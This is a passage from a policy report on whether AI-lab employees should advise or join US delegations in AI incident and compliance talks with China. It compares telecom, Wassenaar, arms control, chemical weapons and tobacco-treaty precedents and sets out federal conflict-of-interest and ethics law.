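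The Postal Service replied that private companies should not negotiate the union's agreements because those agreements bound only national postal services. GAO compared the two systems without deciding who was right. In telecommunications, competing companies had seats on American delegations, which at least reduced the risk that only one of them would influence the government. If a delegation brought an engineer from one AI lab to a session with Chinese officials, the other labs would see it as closer to the postal arrangement than to the telecommunications one.

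GAO also reported a worry that multinational telecommunications companies might have people on more than one country's delegation. Some foreign-owned companies had seats on U.S. delegations. Cable and Wireless, a British company, had an employee at the Atlanta meeting on telephone charges, and Northern Telecom, a Canadian company, had one on a delegation to Honduras in February 1995. The ownership rules of the industry trade committees would have excluded both companies.

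A telecommunications company without a seat can still follow much of the preparation through the State Department's telecommunications advisory committee, which shares the abbreviation ITAC with the trade committees. According to NTIA, the Commerce Department agency for telecommunications policy, each company normally has one member, and the public may attend and join the discussion. Foreign nationals may also attend. This open format is fairer to small companies than a closed trade committee, but officials can hardly discuss their fallback position there.

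Officials can also choose delegation members for reasons unrelated to expertise. In April 2005 the White House kept four industry members off a delegation to a regional telecommunications meeting in Guatemala City because they had given money to Democrats, according to RCR Wireless News' *Bush telecom delegation tack may hurt U.S* (2005). Two of them worked for Nokia and Qualcomm. Gregory Rohde, a telecommunications official under President Clinton, called the policy unwarranted. He pointed to the World Radiocommunication Conference of 2000, where governments met to divide up radio frequencies. A delegation that included Republicans had helped the Clinton administration win support there for third-generation mobile phone frequencies.

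RCR Wireless News notes that members of these delegations have to support American positions even when their companies disagree. Industry lawyers warned that companies without a seat on the delegation might attend conferences on their own and argue for other positions. An AI lab could not do that at a closed session between two governments, so the head of the delegation would have more power over the lab. An engineer who wanted to be invited back would also have a reason not to tell the Treasury Secretary that his plan could not work.

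### Security researchers at the Wassenaar talks

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export license. It had 41 members when a dispute over hacking tools began. It cannot enforce its list, so each member writes the controls into its own law. Every member has to agree before the list can change.

Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) traces the dispute to revelations during the Arab Spring that repressive governments had been spying on dissidents with Western software. In 2013 the British and French governments persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add surveillance tools to the export control list. The new text defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and that either extracts data or makes a program follow outside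 instructions.

The members put controls on products that operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the surveillance kits that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces, but not on the software itself. They also put controls on the technology for developing such software, and this control caused most of the trouble for security researchers.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's database. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that exploits it and sends the company the program with an explanation. Under the 2013 wording, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. She might then need an export license before warning the company, and criminals could find the flaw while she waited.

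A security firm might also have needed a license to send testing software to its own foreign subsidiary, according to SecurityWeek. Four members of Congress pointed out in 2015 that researchers often report flaws to an anonymous email address, so they cannot know the reader's identity or nationality.

The Commerce Department made matters worse in May 2015 by proposing a rule to carry out the controls in the United States. As Hinck explains, the proposal covered more products than the international text, removed exemptions for commercially available software and included no exception for security research. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected, as did independent researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

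The department received 264 public comments, according to the January 2016 hearing transcript in *Wassenaar* (2016), by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In addition, 125 members of Congress had signed a letter to the national security adviser. At the hearing, Michael McCaul, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said he hoped the backlash would stop the State Department from negotiating on such subjects without consulting the people affected.

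Commerce withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list.

Two outside security experts, Iain Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, began working with the American team in June 2016. Moussouris writes in her opinion article for The Hill, *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, that they took part in the meetings of technical experts and helped clarify the language. She adds that they did not represent any department of the US government.

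Their first attempt failed in December 2016, when the members agreed to minor changes in wording but refused the American requests. Moussouris told SecurityWeek that the result was disappointing, but that the team had expected to need another year. Groups of lawmakers from both parties urged the incoming Trump administration to keep trying, and it did.

In December 2017 the members agreed to most of what the researchers needed. Hinck lists four changes:

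- The control on software now applied to products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
- Software that only carries out updates approved by a system's owner or operator became exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents.
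- A note confirmed that governments could still check whether people using the exemptions for disclosure and incident response were complying with the rules.

The Commerce Department wrote the exemption into American rules in 2021, which allowed the researcher in Texas to send her explanation to Germany. The same exemption might let a lab engineer help Chinese officials stop a runaway hacking agent.

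In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris describes how the experts helped. She estimates that 90 percent of the work was negotiating definitions. Countries differ on whether source code counts as "technology", so an exemption that looked adequate in English could have left a French or Japanese researcher unprotected. An official who had read all 264 comments would know what American companies disliked about the old text but might not notice this problem in a new sentence.

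The exemptions also depended on what someone meant to do with the technology. Arms control officials dislike such exemptions because a dishonest exporter can easily claim a good purpose. Moussouris said that the American negotiators won the argument with specific technical examples. She mentioned WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in May 2017. Defenders had to share the attackers' code across borders to study it, and no licensing office could have kept up.

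Bill Wright, Symantec's head of government affairs, told CyberScoop that the definition of intrusion software was still far too broad under the new text.

The public accounts of the talks do not mention a nondisclosure agreement or a clearance for either expert. The experts must have seen at least some of the draft text to work on its wording. It is not known whether they also saw the American fallback position or intelligence about what other governments would accept.

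Wassenaar members treat the information they exchange as confidential, yet Moussouris talked to reporters about the negotiations soon after the vote. She explained the arguments over definitions, but her comments in The Hill and CyberScoop did not name the governments that had resisted. She may have promised not to name them, or she may simply have been tactful.

Moussouris's formal status is also unclear. SecurityWeek called her an industry adviser to the delegation, Hinck called her a technical adviser, and CyberScoop called her an independent security researcher. An adviser who speaks for an industry has different duties from one the government appoints for personal expertise. Moussouris's article does not identify Mulholland's employer, so readers cannot judge what his company stood to gain.

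The experts joined three months after Pritzker announced the change in American policy, so they did not cause it. Industry and Congress had already brought it about from outside. The experts may have helped the United States get what it wanted, but the timing does not prove it. The same two experts were on the team when the talks failed in 2016. By the time the talks succeeded, WannaCry had provided a vivid example, and the Americans had spent another year on persuasion.

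The 2013 negotiations are a rough comparison. If McCaul was right that the negotiators had not consulted the industry, they accepted wording that any professional who reported software flaws could have told them was unworkable. But a few phone calls to researchers might have prevented the mistake without giving any of them a seat on the delegation. Moussouris's account of the definitions is better evidence for having experts at the meetings, although she was one of those experts.

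The case was also unusually easy in two respects. First, security companies had business reasons for wanting the exemptions, but independent researchers wanted them too, and Hinck notes that human rights and internet freedom groups had joined industry in opposing the 2015 rule. Labs are likely to disagree much more about a test that every advanced AI model has to pass, since one lab's model may pass easily while another's needs six months of work. Second, although Russia belonged to Wassenaar, most of the other governments in the negotiations were American allies. Telling them how hackers break into computers carried less risk than telling Chinese officials how an American AI model escaped its controls.

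## Company experts as temporary government officials

An engineer who advises a delegation as her AI lab's representative may openly argue for the lab. If the Treasury instead appoints her as a temporary official, she owes her loyalty to the government, and advising on a rule that affects the lab can be a crime. The head of the delegation can also let her speak for the United States, which the trade statute does not allow company advisers to do.

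The Department of Commerce's *Summary of Ethics Rules* (2022), which covers the department's trade staff, requires officials to put loyalty to the Constitution, the law and ethical principles above private gain. It also bars them from making unauthorized promises on the government's behalf. An engineer who promised Chinese officials a reporting deadline without the Treasury's agreement would break this rule.

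### A temporary appointment

Experts whom the government needs only briefly usually become special government employees. An agency can appoint them with or without pay, full time or for occasional days, as long as it expects them to serve no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. Congress created the category in 1962. The year before, President Kennedy had warned that overly broad conflict-of-interest rules would make it needlessly hard to recruit qualified people, according to *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) by the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch.

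The adapted rules let the engineer keep her job at the lab. The lab can continue paying her because the law against outside pay for government work does not apply to special government employees.

Under the Department of Commerce's *Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2012), she could also still represent the lab before federal agencies, except on contracts, licenses and other matters with named parties that she had worked on as an official. From the 61st day of her service, she also could not represent it on any matter with named parties pending before the department that appointed her.

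A company expert appointed as a special government employee would have to file a financial disclosure report, which government lawyers use to look for conflicts of interest. These reports are usually confidential, so a rival lab would not learn what she owned.

### What section 208 forbids

The main conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to both temporary and permanent officials. It bars them from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that they know will have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests. The interests of their spouse, their minor children, their outside employer and any company they are seeking a job with count as their own. A willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

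The engineer therefore has a conflict even if she doesn't own a single share, because the lab employs her.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) uses examples to explain the law's terms, including "particular matter." A safety rule for every employer in the country is not a particular matter because it affects a large and diverse group, but a rule that applies only to meatpacking plants is. In foreign policy, deciding how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, but deciding whether to close a specific oil pipeline in the war zone is.

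By this reasoning, the engineer could probably help officials consider whether the United States and China should cooperate on AI at all, but she could not help them write a reporting rule for the few labs that train the most advanced models.

A company expert on a delegation could not avoid the law by leaving the decision to someone else, because recommending or advising can count as substantial participation under the regulations. If she passes the head of the delegation a note that changes the American answer on a reporting deadline, she has taken part in that decision. An engineer who only set up the delegation's secure laptops would probably not be breaking the law.

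The size of the effect on her finances does not matter, as long as an effect is a real possibility. But regulators have made some exceptions for small holdings of shares.

### An engineer with $2 million in shares

Suppose the engineer's lab is publicly traded and she owns $2 million of its stock. How much of it she could keep depends on the session's topics.

| Subject of the session | Does section 208 apply? | Shares she could keep |
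|---|---|---|
| Whether the two countries should cooperate on AI | Probably not | Any amount |
| A reporting rule for all advanced AI labs | Yes | $25,000 in one company, and $50,000 across the industry |
| An accident at her own lab | Yes | $15,000 |

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the basic limit from $5,000 to $15,000. According to the Commerce Department's 2022 summary, both limits in the table were still in force.

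The engineer's holding is 80 times the higher limit. If a new reporting rule moved the lab's share price by 5 percent, she would gain or lose $100,000. With $25,000 in shares, she would gain or lose $1,250, which is much less likely to influence her advice.

To get down to $25,000, she would have to sell $1,975,000 of stock, almost 99 percent of her holding. If she also owned $30,000 of shares in another AI company, she would exceed the industry limit and have to sell some of those too. If she kept exactly $25,000 and the price rose before the next session, she would be over the limit again.

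Suppose the shares were worth $400,000 when she received them. Selling them all would produce a taxable gain of $1.6 million, and she would owe $320,000 in federal capital gains tax at 20 percent. She would probably have owed tax eventually, but she would have to pay it early for a few weeks' work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) provides for certificates that let some officials defer this tax when they sell to avoid a conflict of interest, but federal tax law excludes special government employees from this deferral.

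A company expert might not be able to sell her shares at all. Companies that have just gone public commonly forbid staff to sell for several months. The National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005) notes that scientists at small companies often receive shares that have no ready market, or unvested options, which they do not yet fully own. A forced sale can also come before a young company's research has produced a return.

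Even if she sold everything, her job would still give her a conflict of interest. She would have to resign, and she could not have an arrangement to return, because the law also covers future employers. For about a year afterward, she would normally need special authorization to work on a matter in which her old lab was a party, such as an inquiry into its accident.

The engineer could keep her shares and her job by recusing herself from every matter that would affect the lab. She might explain to the delegation why advanced models are hard to control, then leave when it began to discuss a reporting rule, though the delegation would probably need her most during that discussion. Recusal works better for an official with many duties, such as a Treasury economist who owns shares in one bank and can hand that bank's file to a colleague.

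The official who appointed the engineer could grant a waiver allowing her to take part, but only after finding in writing that her financial interest was not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Under *Individual Waivers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official can consider the size of the holding, its share of her wealth, how sensitive the matter is, how much the government needs her and whether changing her duties would reduce the problem. The official could more easily approve a $2 million holding for a billionaire than for an engineer whose savings are nearly all in that stock.

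A more generous waiver lets the government weigh its need for someone's services against the risk of a conflict of interest. But it covers only special government employees on formal advisory committees, and a delegation is not such a committee. The Treasury could put the engineer on a committee and ask for her advice before the delegation left, but the waiver would not cover her work as an official at the session. Agencies must also release waivers to the public on request, so rival labs might learn about hers.

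The rules are less strict for university staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets an official on leave from a university work on general rules that affect the university, as long as the rules do not single it out. A computer science professor on leave who owned no AI stock could help write the reporting rule, but an engineer on leave from a lab could not. Many professors consult for labs, though, so officials would still need to check who else pays them.

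Under Section 208, the engineer could lawfully tell the head of the delegation that the reporting deadline was too short if she came as a company adviser, but the same advice could be a crime if she became an official and kept her job at the lab. The law makes sense if officials want neutral advice from her. If they mainly want to know what labs can do, they can ask her as an outsider and check her answer with someone else.

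### The Defense Department's staff exchange

The Pentagon can borrow a company's employee without hiring her. Congress created the exchange program for this in 2016, in section 1599g of title 10 of the U.S. Code, and the program also sends Pentagon staff to companies. The Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025) gives the basic terms. An assignment lasts from three months to two years, and the parties can renew it for up to four years in total. The company keeps paying its employee and cannot bill the government for her salary under a federal contract. The Pentagon, the company and the employee must sign a written agreement. At least 20 percent of the company staff the Pentagon accepts each year must come from small businesses.

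The Trade Secrets Act and section 208 apply to the borrowed employee as if she worked for the department. Section 1599g of the U.S. Code, *Public-private Talent Exchange*, adds a stricter rule about what she may learn. In the version current in April 2026, she "shall not have access to any trade secrets" or to any other nonpublic information of commercial value to the company that sent her. CustomsMobile's text of an earlier Pentagon exchange program contains almost the same words, so Congress has chosen this rule more than once.

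This rule tries to keep people from learning secrets, whereas most secrecy rules let people learn them and rely on them not to misuse them. It suits a cybersecurity engineer who spends six months repairing an Army payroll system, because the Army can keep her away from contract bids and her employer's competitors.

An AI compliance session would be much harder to fit within the rule. If Chinese officials proposed that labs report serious incidents within 48 hours, a lab that knew this before its rivals could start building a monitoring system early. An explanation of an accident at another American lab might contain that lab's trade secrets, and a Chinese lab's account of a failed safeguard could save an American lab months of research. The statute does not define commercial value, but even a narrow reading would probably cover most of this information.

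The engineer could not sit through the whole session, but she could still do some narrow jobs. If the two governments used a published method to test an AI model that anyone can download, she could check whether the Chinese team had run the test correctly, because she would learn little of value to her lab. Officials could also ask her to examine a single computer log in a separate room, if they had first removed anything that revealed how the other lab's model worked.

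Section 1599g also bars borrowed staff from doing "inherently governmental" work. Federal contracting rules put the conduct of foreign relations in that category, so the engineer could not negotiate, though she might be able to give technical advice. The Secretary of Defense could allow exceptions in writing until Congress removed that power in 2021. The law provides for assignments to the Defense Department, but the Treasury leads the US–China AI dialogue.

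### The Army's technology executives

In June 2025, the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and put them in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who would work on targeted projects.

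The executives would not recuse themselves from business with the Pentagon, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article. Within days of their commissioning ceremony, OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract. Palantir already had large defense contracts, including a $759 million Army contract for AI development. The article does not suggest that the executives' Army roles helped their companies win this work, but the timing made the conflict of interest easy to see.

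Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, replied that the four did not make purchasing decisions and were not senior decision-makers. He said the Army wanted competition and had no interest in favoring a company. Another spokesman, Colonel Dave Butler, said there was "plenty of precedent" for such programs, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*. Butler also told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Army would try to prevent conflicts between the new officers' duties and their companies' interests.

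Warren's answer covers only part of the problem, because advice can count as participation under section 208. If Sankar recommended that the Army buy a kind of battlefield software that Palantir sells, he might have a conflict even if someone else signed the contract, depending on how specific the advice was and on any waiver he held.

Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing in technical talent, but nearly all of them criticized how the Army had done it. Several officials feared that any later contract with one of the companies would look like favoritism, even if it was won fairly. Military.com also found almost no systematic oversight of possible conflicts.

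On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, MeriTalk reports. The group pointed out in its letter that the executives had kept their jobs in industry. The Army nevertheless expanded the program, commissioning three more technology leaders in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer, for a total of seven, according to The Next Web. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* credits the first group with strategic advice on the service's main challenges. This is the Army's assessment of its own program and does not establish whether the advice was neutral.

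A delegation that copied this model would have an adviser who held government rank while working for a lab. Chinese officials might reasonably assume that a lieutenant colonel spoke for the American government. The head of the delegation would still need to know which of the adviser's recommendations would also benefit the lab.

### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that the first group of about 1,000 technologists would work for two years at agencies such as the Defense Department and the IRS. Most would be early in their careers, but companies including OpenAI, Palantir, Meta and xAI would also let some engineering managers take leave to join.

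Tech Force members work full time for more than 130 days, so they are ordinary federal employees and the ban on outside pay applies to them. This was a problem for managers whose stock awards would continue to vest while they were in government, because they might have had to give up those awards. OPM did not require them to sell stock they already owned.

In March 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel considered an employee who received a stock award in December 2024, vesting in equal quarterly installments over three years, and who joined the government in January 2026 for a year. It concluded that the vesting would generally not be illegal pay for government work, because the company had made the award earlier under its normal policy and would treat employees on other kinds of leave the same way.

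Such an employee with a $900,000 award would receive $300,000 of stock during the year, in quarterly installments of $75,000. Each installment would be three times the higher small-holding limit under section 208, so the employee would need to stay out of matters affecting the company even if they had owned no shares on arrival.

OPM had asked the lawyers to assume that. It had also told them that members would work on discrete technology projects and not make policy. The opinion relied partly on these assumptions to conclude that members would have little ability to influence the government for their companies. An engineer who advised the Treasury Secretary during talks on AI rules would be much more able to do so. The opinion also did not cover executives' more complicated pay or stock awards at startups.

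Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that section 208 was the danger (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). He said that someone who owned AI stock and advised the government on AI would have been a "no-go" in the Bush administration. The Tech Force is meant partly to help agencies use AI, so a manager from an AI lab might have to avoid much of the program's work.

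Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), questioned whether the recruits would serve the public or steer decisions in their employers' favor. She also asked why the government was replacing technologists after pushing thousands of them out. She did not object to recruits who left their companies before joining.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said at the launch that officials had worked through the conflict-of-interest issues. He told Fortune (2026) that safeguards would include keeping company recruits out of jobs where they would make purchasing decisions. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argues that a strict divide between public and private careers denies the government the skills of the 98 percent of American workers who do not work for it. He adds that forcing recruits to give up stock they had already earned would have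 been unworkable.

His argument is strong for a manager who fixes a tax agency's software, because that work has little effect on an AI lab's value. It is weaker for a company expert on a delegation, because the expert's special knowledge and the employer's interests usually concern the same rule.

In June 2026 Kupor reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of stock in Robinhood, a trading company that was also a Tech Force partner. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked OPM's inspector general to determine whether he had broken section 208 by working on the program while he owned the shares. An OPM spokesperson said that ethics officials had not required him to sell because the agency had no financial relationship with Robinhood. The complaint does not establish that he broke the law, but it involves a holding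 about as large as the engineer's, and the dispute became public only after he had sold.

### Going back to the lab

An engineer who serves as a temporary official will remember what she heard when she returns to her lab. She must not use or disclose the nonpublic information she learned in government. But if she knows that both governments favor a particular safety test, she may find it hard to recommend that her team prepare for a different one. Her manager may never learn why she recommended one test over another, and officials would struggle to prove that she had misused the information.

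The main law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, does little to limit the work company experts do when they return to their companies, because it mostly restricts contact with the government. An engineer who returned to her lab after serving as an official could never represent it to federal officials on a contract, investigation or other matter with named parties that she had worked on in government. She could still help design the lab's products from the day after she left government.

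Under one part of section 207, a former official who worked on certain ongoing negotiations may not use confidential information from them to advise anyone else about those negotiations for a year after leaving. This would stop the engineer from helping her lab prepare a response to the next Chinese proposal. But the rule covers only treaties that need the Senate's consent and trade negotiations under a 1988 law, so it probably would not apply to talks about a less formal channel for AI incidents.

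Congress loosened the rules for the Pentagon's exchange in the annual defense act passed in December 2025, which removed section 207 from the laws that apply to borrowed company staff. An October 2025 copy of the U.S. Code's *Public-private talent exchange* still listed it. The House Armed Services Committee says in a summary that the act improved the exchange program, but does not explain this change. A returning engineer can now contact the Pentagon for her company about a project she worked on there without breaking section 207. The ban on access to commercially valuable information remains.

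Under the exchange, a Defense Department employee who spends a year at a company must then work for the government for two more years. The law has no comparable rule to keep a company's employee away from sensitive work when she returns to the company.

The Tech Force treats participants' return to the private sector as a benefit. Kupor said they could take new skills and expertise back to their old jobs, and OPM says partner companies will help other members find private jobs afterwards. This is harmless if the expertise is in running a large software project, but if it includes what Chinese officials said about their labs' failures, the company gains information that its competitors cannot get.

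Before appointing the engineer, the Treasury could require her to spend six months after the talks on work unrelated to their subject, and have the lab agree in writing. That would give some of the information time to become public or go out of date. But the lab would lose a leading engineer for much longer than the talks, so it might offer someone less useful. The Treasury would also depend on the lab to enforce the agreement, unless it was prepared to check what she worked on.

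## Delegations without company staff

If no lab employee joined the delegation, the Treasury would not have to police what a returning engineer worked on. Officials could still ask the labs for help, but only officials would hear what the other government said.

Leaving company staff off the delegation suits compliance talks because governments made the promises under discussion. If an American lab hid an AI incident that Washington had promised to report, Chinese officials would complain to Washington, not to the lab. The American delegation would have to decide whether to admit the failure, dispute it or promise an investigation. If an engineer from that lab were in the room, the American officials might hesitate to say that the lab had hidden the incident from them. Bringing an engineer from a rival lab instead could also cause problems, because that engineer might be too eager to blame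 a competitor.

Officials have no employer in the industry to favor, so they can accept a reporting duty that is expensive for every lab without risking their jobs or savings. However, an agency may want to hide its own mistake, and an official who hopes to work for a lab someday has a reason to treat it leniently. The conflict-of-interest law does not cover officials who merely expect to apply for a job later.

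Security researchers helped with definitions at the Wassenaar talks, which suggests that the case for excluding company staff is weaker while governments are still drafting the rules. In a compliance commission, the rules are already written, and the two sides mostly argue about what happened.

### Who staffed the arms control commissions

The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) names the people who led the US–Soviet compliance commission. Sidney Graybeal was the American commissioner, and Frank Serio, an Air Force general, was his deputy. A general and a diplomat led the Soviet side.

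Graybeal was himself a missile expert. He had been a CIA analyst and helped brief President Kennedy on the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. The government therefore did not need to borrow a technical leader from Boeing, the main contractor for the Minuteman missile.

The paper does not list the advisers or their agencies. Neither do the State Department's short notes on the New START commission, so a contractor's employee could have attended a session without any public record of it. But the delegations had little need for contractor staff. The Air Force owned the Minuteman missiles and ran the silos, so it could explain what its crews were doing when Soviet officials complained about the shelters over the silos. If only a contractor such as Boeing knew the answer to a technical question, the Air Force could get it from the company and give the delegation a government paper.

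Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, run by the contractor Hercules. The US government set up an agency to escort the inspectors, and the two governments handled disputes in their own commission.

Graybeal's delegation worked from instructions that the president had approved, so a contractor that wanted to change the American position would have had more success lobbying in Washington than speaking privately to a delegate in Geneva.

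This method is harder to copy in talks on AI. The government does not own the labs' models, and buying access to one does not normally entitle it to the lab's training records. There is also less time. The US–China meeting in New York in September 2026 lasted two days. According to the CIA, the commission's first eight sessions lasted from 16 days to 11 weeks, and the commissioners could write to each other between sessions, so a delegation puzzled by a Soviet complaint had time to send a question home and wait for the answer.

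### The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, faced a problem more like the one with AI, because civilian factories make many of the ingredients for chemical weapons. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that most weapons treaties affect only the government and its contractors, while this one affected thousands of private companies. It could cover even a maker of ballpoint pens, because some ink solvents can also be used to make mustard gas.

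The global chemical industry took an active part in the talks from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The main US participant was the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that the association's 193 member companies had more than 90 percent of US capacity for making basic chemicals.

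According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, the industry helped write the rules on inspections and confidential business information, and the association tested the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants.

Company staff can take part in a trial inspection without hearing anything the Soviet delegation says. In a trial inspection, a team plays the part of foreign inspectors at a working plant. The team might ask to see a reactor, check purchase records and take a sample from a pipe. If the sample would reveal a secret formula, the plant's managers can say so, and they and the team can look for another way to prove that the plant is not making a weapon.

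Governments could then present the results as their own. In February 1992, Australia's delegation submitted a report on a trial inspection and a survey of the Australian chemical industry, according to a document list from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty.

It is unclear whether any government put a company employee on its delegation. An "active part" in the talks could mean advice given at home, meetings with diplomats in Geneva or a seat on a delegation. The United States was willing to put telephone company staff on delegations in the 1990s, so a chemical company employee on one would not have been surprising. The convention therefore does not prove that excluding company staff works, but a company does not need a seat at the talks to help with a trial inspection or a draft rule on trade secrets.

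The industry also had its own reasons to help. Its top priorities were to protect trade secrets and keep the burden on business reasonable, and it wanted to repair the damage to its reputation from Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide used in the Vietnam War. Keeping companies off a delegation limits what they learn about the other government, but they can still press their own government for the rules they want.

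An AI lab could run a similar trial before a delegation left. Officials might invent an incident in which a model breaks into a hospital's network, then time how long the lab takes to confirm it. If the lab needed 60 hours, the delegation would know that a 48-hour deadline was too short, without having to tell the lab that Beijing had proposed one. Officials would want to repeat the exercise at other labs, since a lab that disliked the deadline would have a reason to work slowly.

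### The tobacco treaty's rule

Public health has an unusually strict rule on company staff. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Under its guidelines, governments should not nominate anyone for a delegation who works for the tobacco industry or for "any entity working to further its interests". They should also exclude representatives of state-owned tobacco companies.

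The parties adopted the guidelines unanimously in 2008, according to Corporate Accountability's *Letter from government delegates*. The letter describes the conflict between the industry's interests and public health as "irreconcilable". The treaty succeeds if people smoke less, which means the industry sells fewer cigarettes. Michél Legendre of Corporate Accountability, a group that campaigns against the industry's influence, says in Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics* that industry representatives on delegations had hamstrung governments' ability to do what was right for public health. He was arguing for tighter rules at the time, so his account is not neutral evidence of how much harm the representatives did.

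The rule has limits even for tobacco. The guidelines use the word "should" and preserve each country's right to set its own tobacco policy. Governments later agreed to declare, when naming delegates, that they had observed Article 5.3. Corporate Accountability (2021) explains that each government can adapt the declaration's form to its own laws, so the system depends heavily on governments' honesty. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it.

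The comparison with AI is loose. No lab wants its model to hack a hospital, so labs and governments share some of the aims of an incident channel. Their interests would clash more directly if the two governments discussed a limit on training larger models, which could reduce the labs' future sales much as a tobacco tax reduces a cigarette maker's. Governments can also learn what cigarettes do from doctors and economists outside the tobacco industry, but much of the knowledge about an unreleased AI model stays inside the lab that made it.

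The rule's provision on state-owned companies would matter in talks with China. If the United States left lab engineers off its delegation but China brought one from a state-backed lab, that lab would hear both governments' positions while American labs heard neither. To avoid this, both governments would have to agree to the exclusion.

### Who could replace a lab engineer

The most obvious replacement for company staff is an official who tests AI models. The Commerce Department has a small office of such officials, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Someone with his background could offer a delegation much of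 what a lab engineer could, without working for a lab.

CAISSI can also get help from companies while keeping the decisions for itself. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test that the company Scale AI built with the center, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale ran about 30 models on the test, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

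A delegation could discuss this test with Chinese officials without bringing anyone from Scale. But it should know who made the test, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

**Research centers and national laboratories.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's tests of advanced models. These centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, so they would be a good source of advisers for a delegation.

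A ban on "company staff" would need careful wording because contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so a nuclear scientist at Livermore is technically a contractor's employee. The ban should depend on whether the employer builds or sells the technology under discussion. Officials would still have to look at partnerships, since the Energy Department, as Transformer notes, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

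Academics can be more independent than company staff, but few have tested a model before its release. CAISI also takes outside experts as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Before putting a guest researcher on a delegation, officials would need to check that the person did not still work at an AI lab.

**Written questions** let officials consult every lab on equal terms. The Treasury could ask ten labs how long each took to confirm its last five security incidents, then compare the replies. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) similarly had staff from chemical trade associations and national laboratories review its 1993 paper on the chemical weapons treaty, but took full responsibility for what it published.

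The weakness is that a lab's lawyers may write the answers. The lawyers can be vague without committing a crime, although knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer on an important point is illegal. An official who doesn't know the subject may not notice what is missing, and getting an answer to a follow-up question can take days.

A faster method is to keep company staff nearby but outside the room. If Chinese officials produced a computer log and said an American model had attacked a power company, the head of the delegation could call a break and ask a lab engineer down the hall whether the log looked genuine. The engineer would not hear the rest of the session but would learn something from the question. If the session had a privacy rule like that of the arms control commissions, the head of the delegation might need Chinese consent before showing the engineer the log. The usual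 rules on nondisclosure agreements and clearances would still apply.

### Do only the labs understand the newest models?

The main objection to all these substitutes is that officials' and professors' knowledge of AI models is always out of date. Labs release new models every few months and use stronger ones internally, so an evaluator who knows last spring's model may misjudge the one that caused an incident this week.

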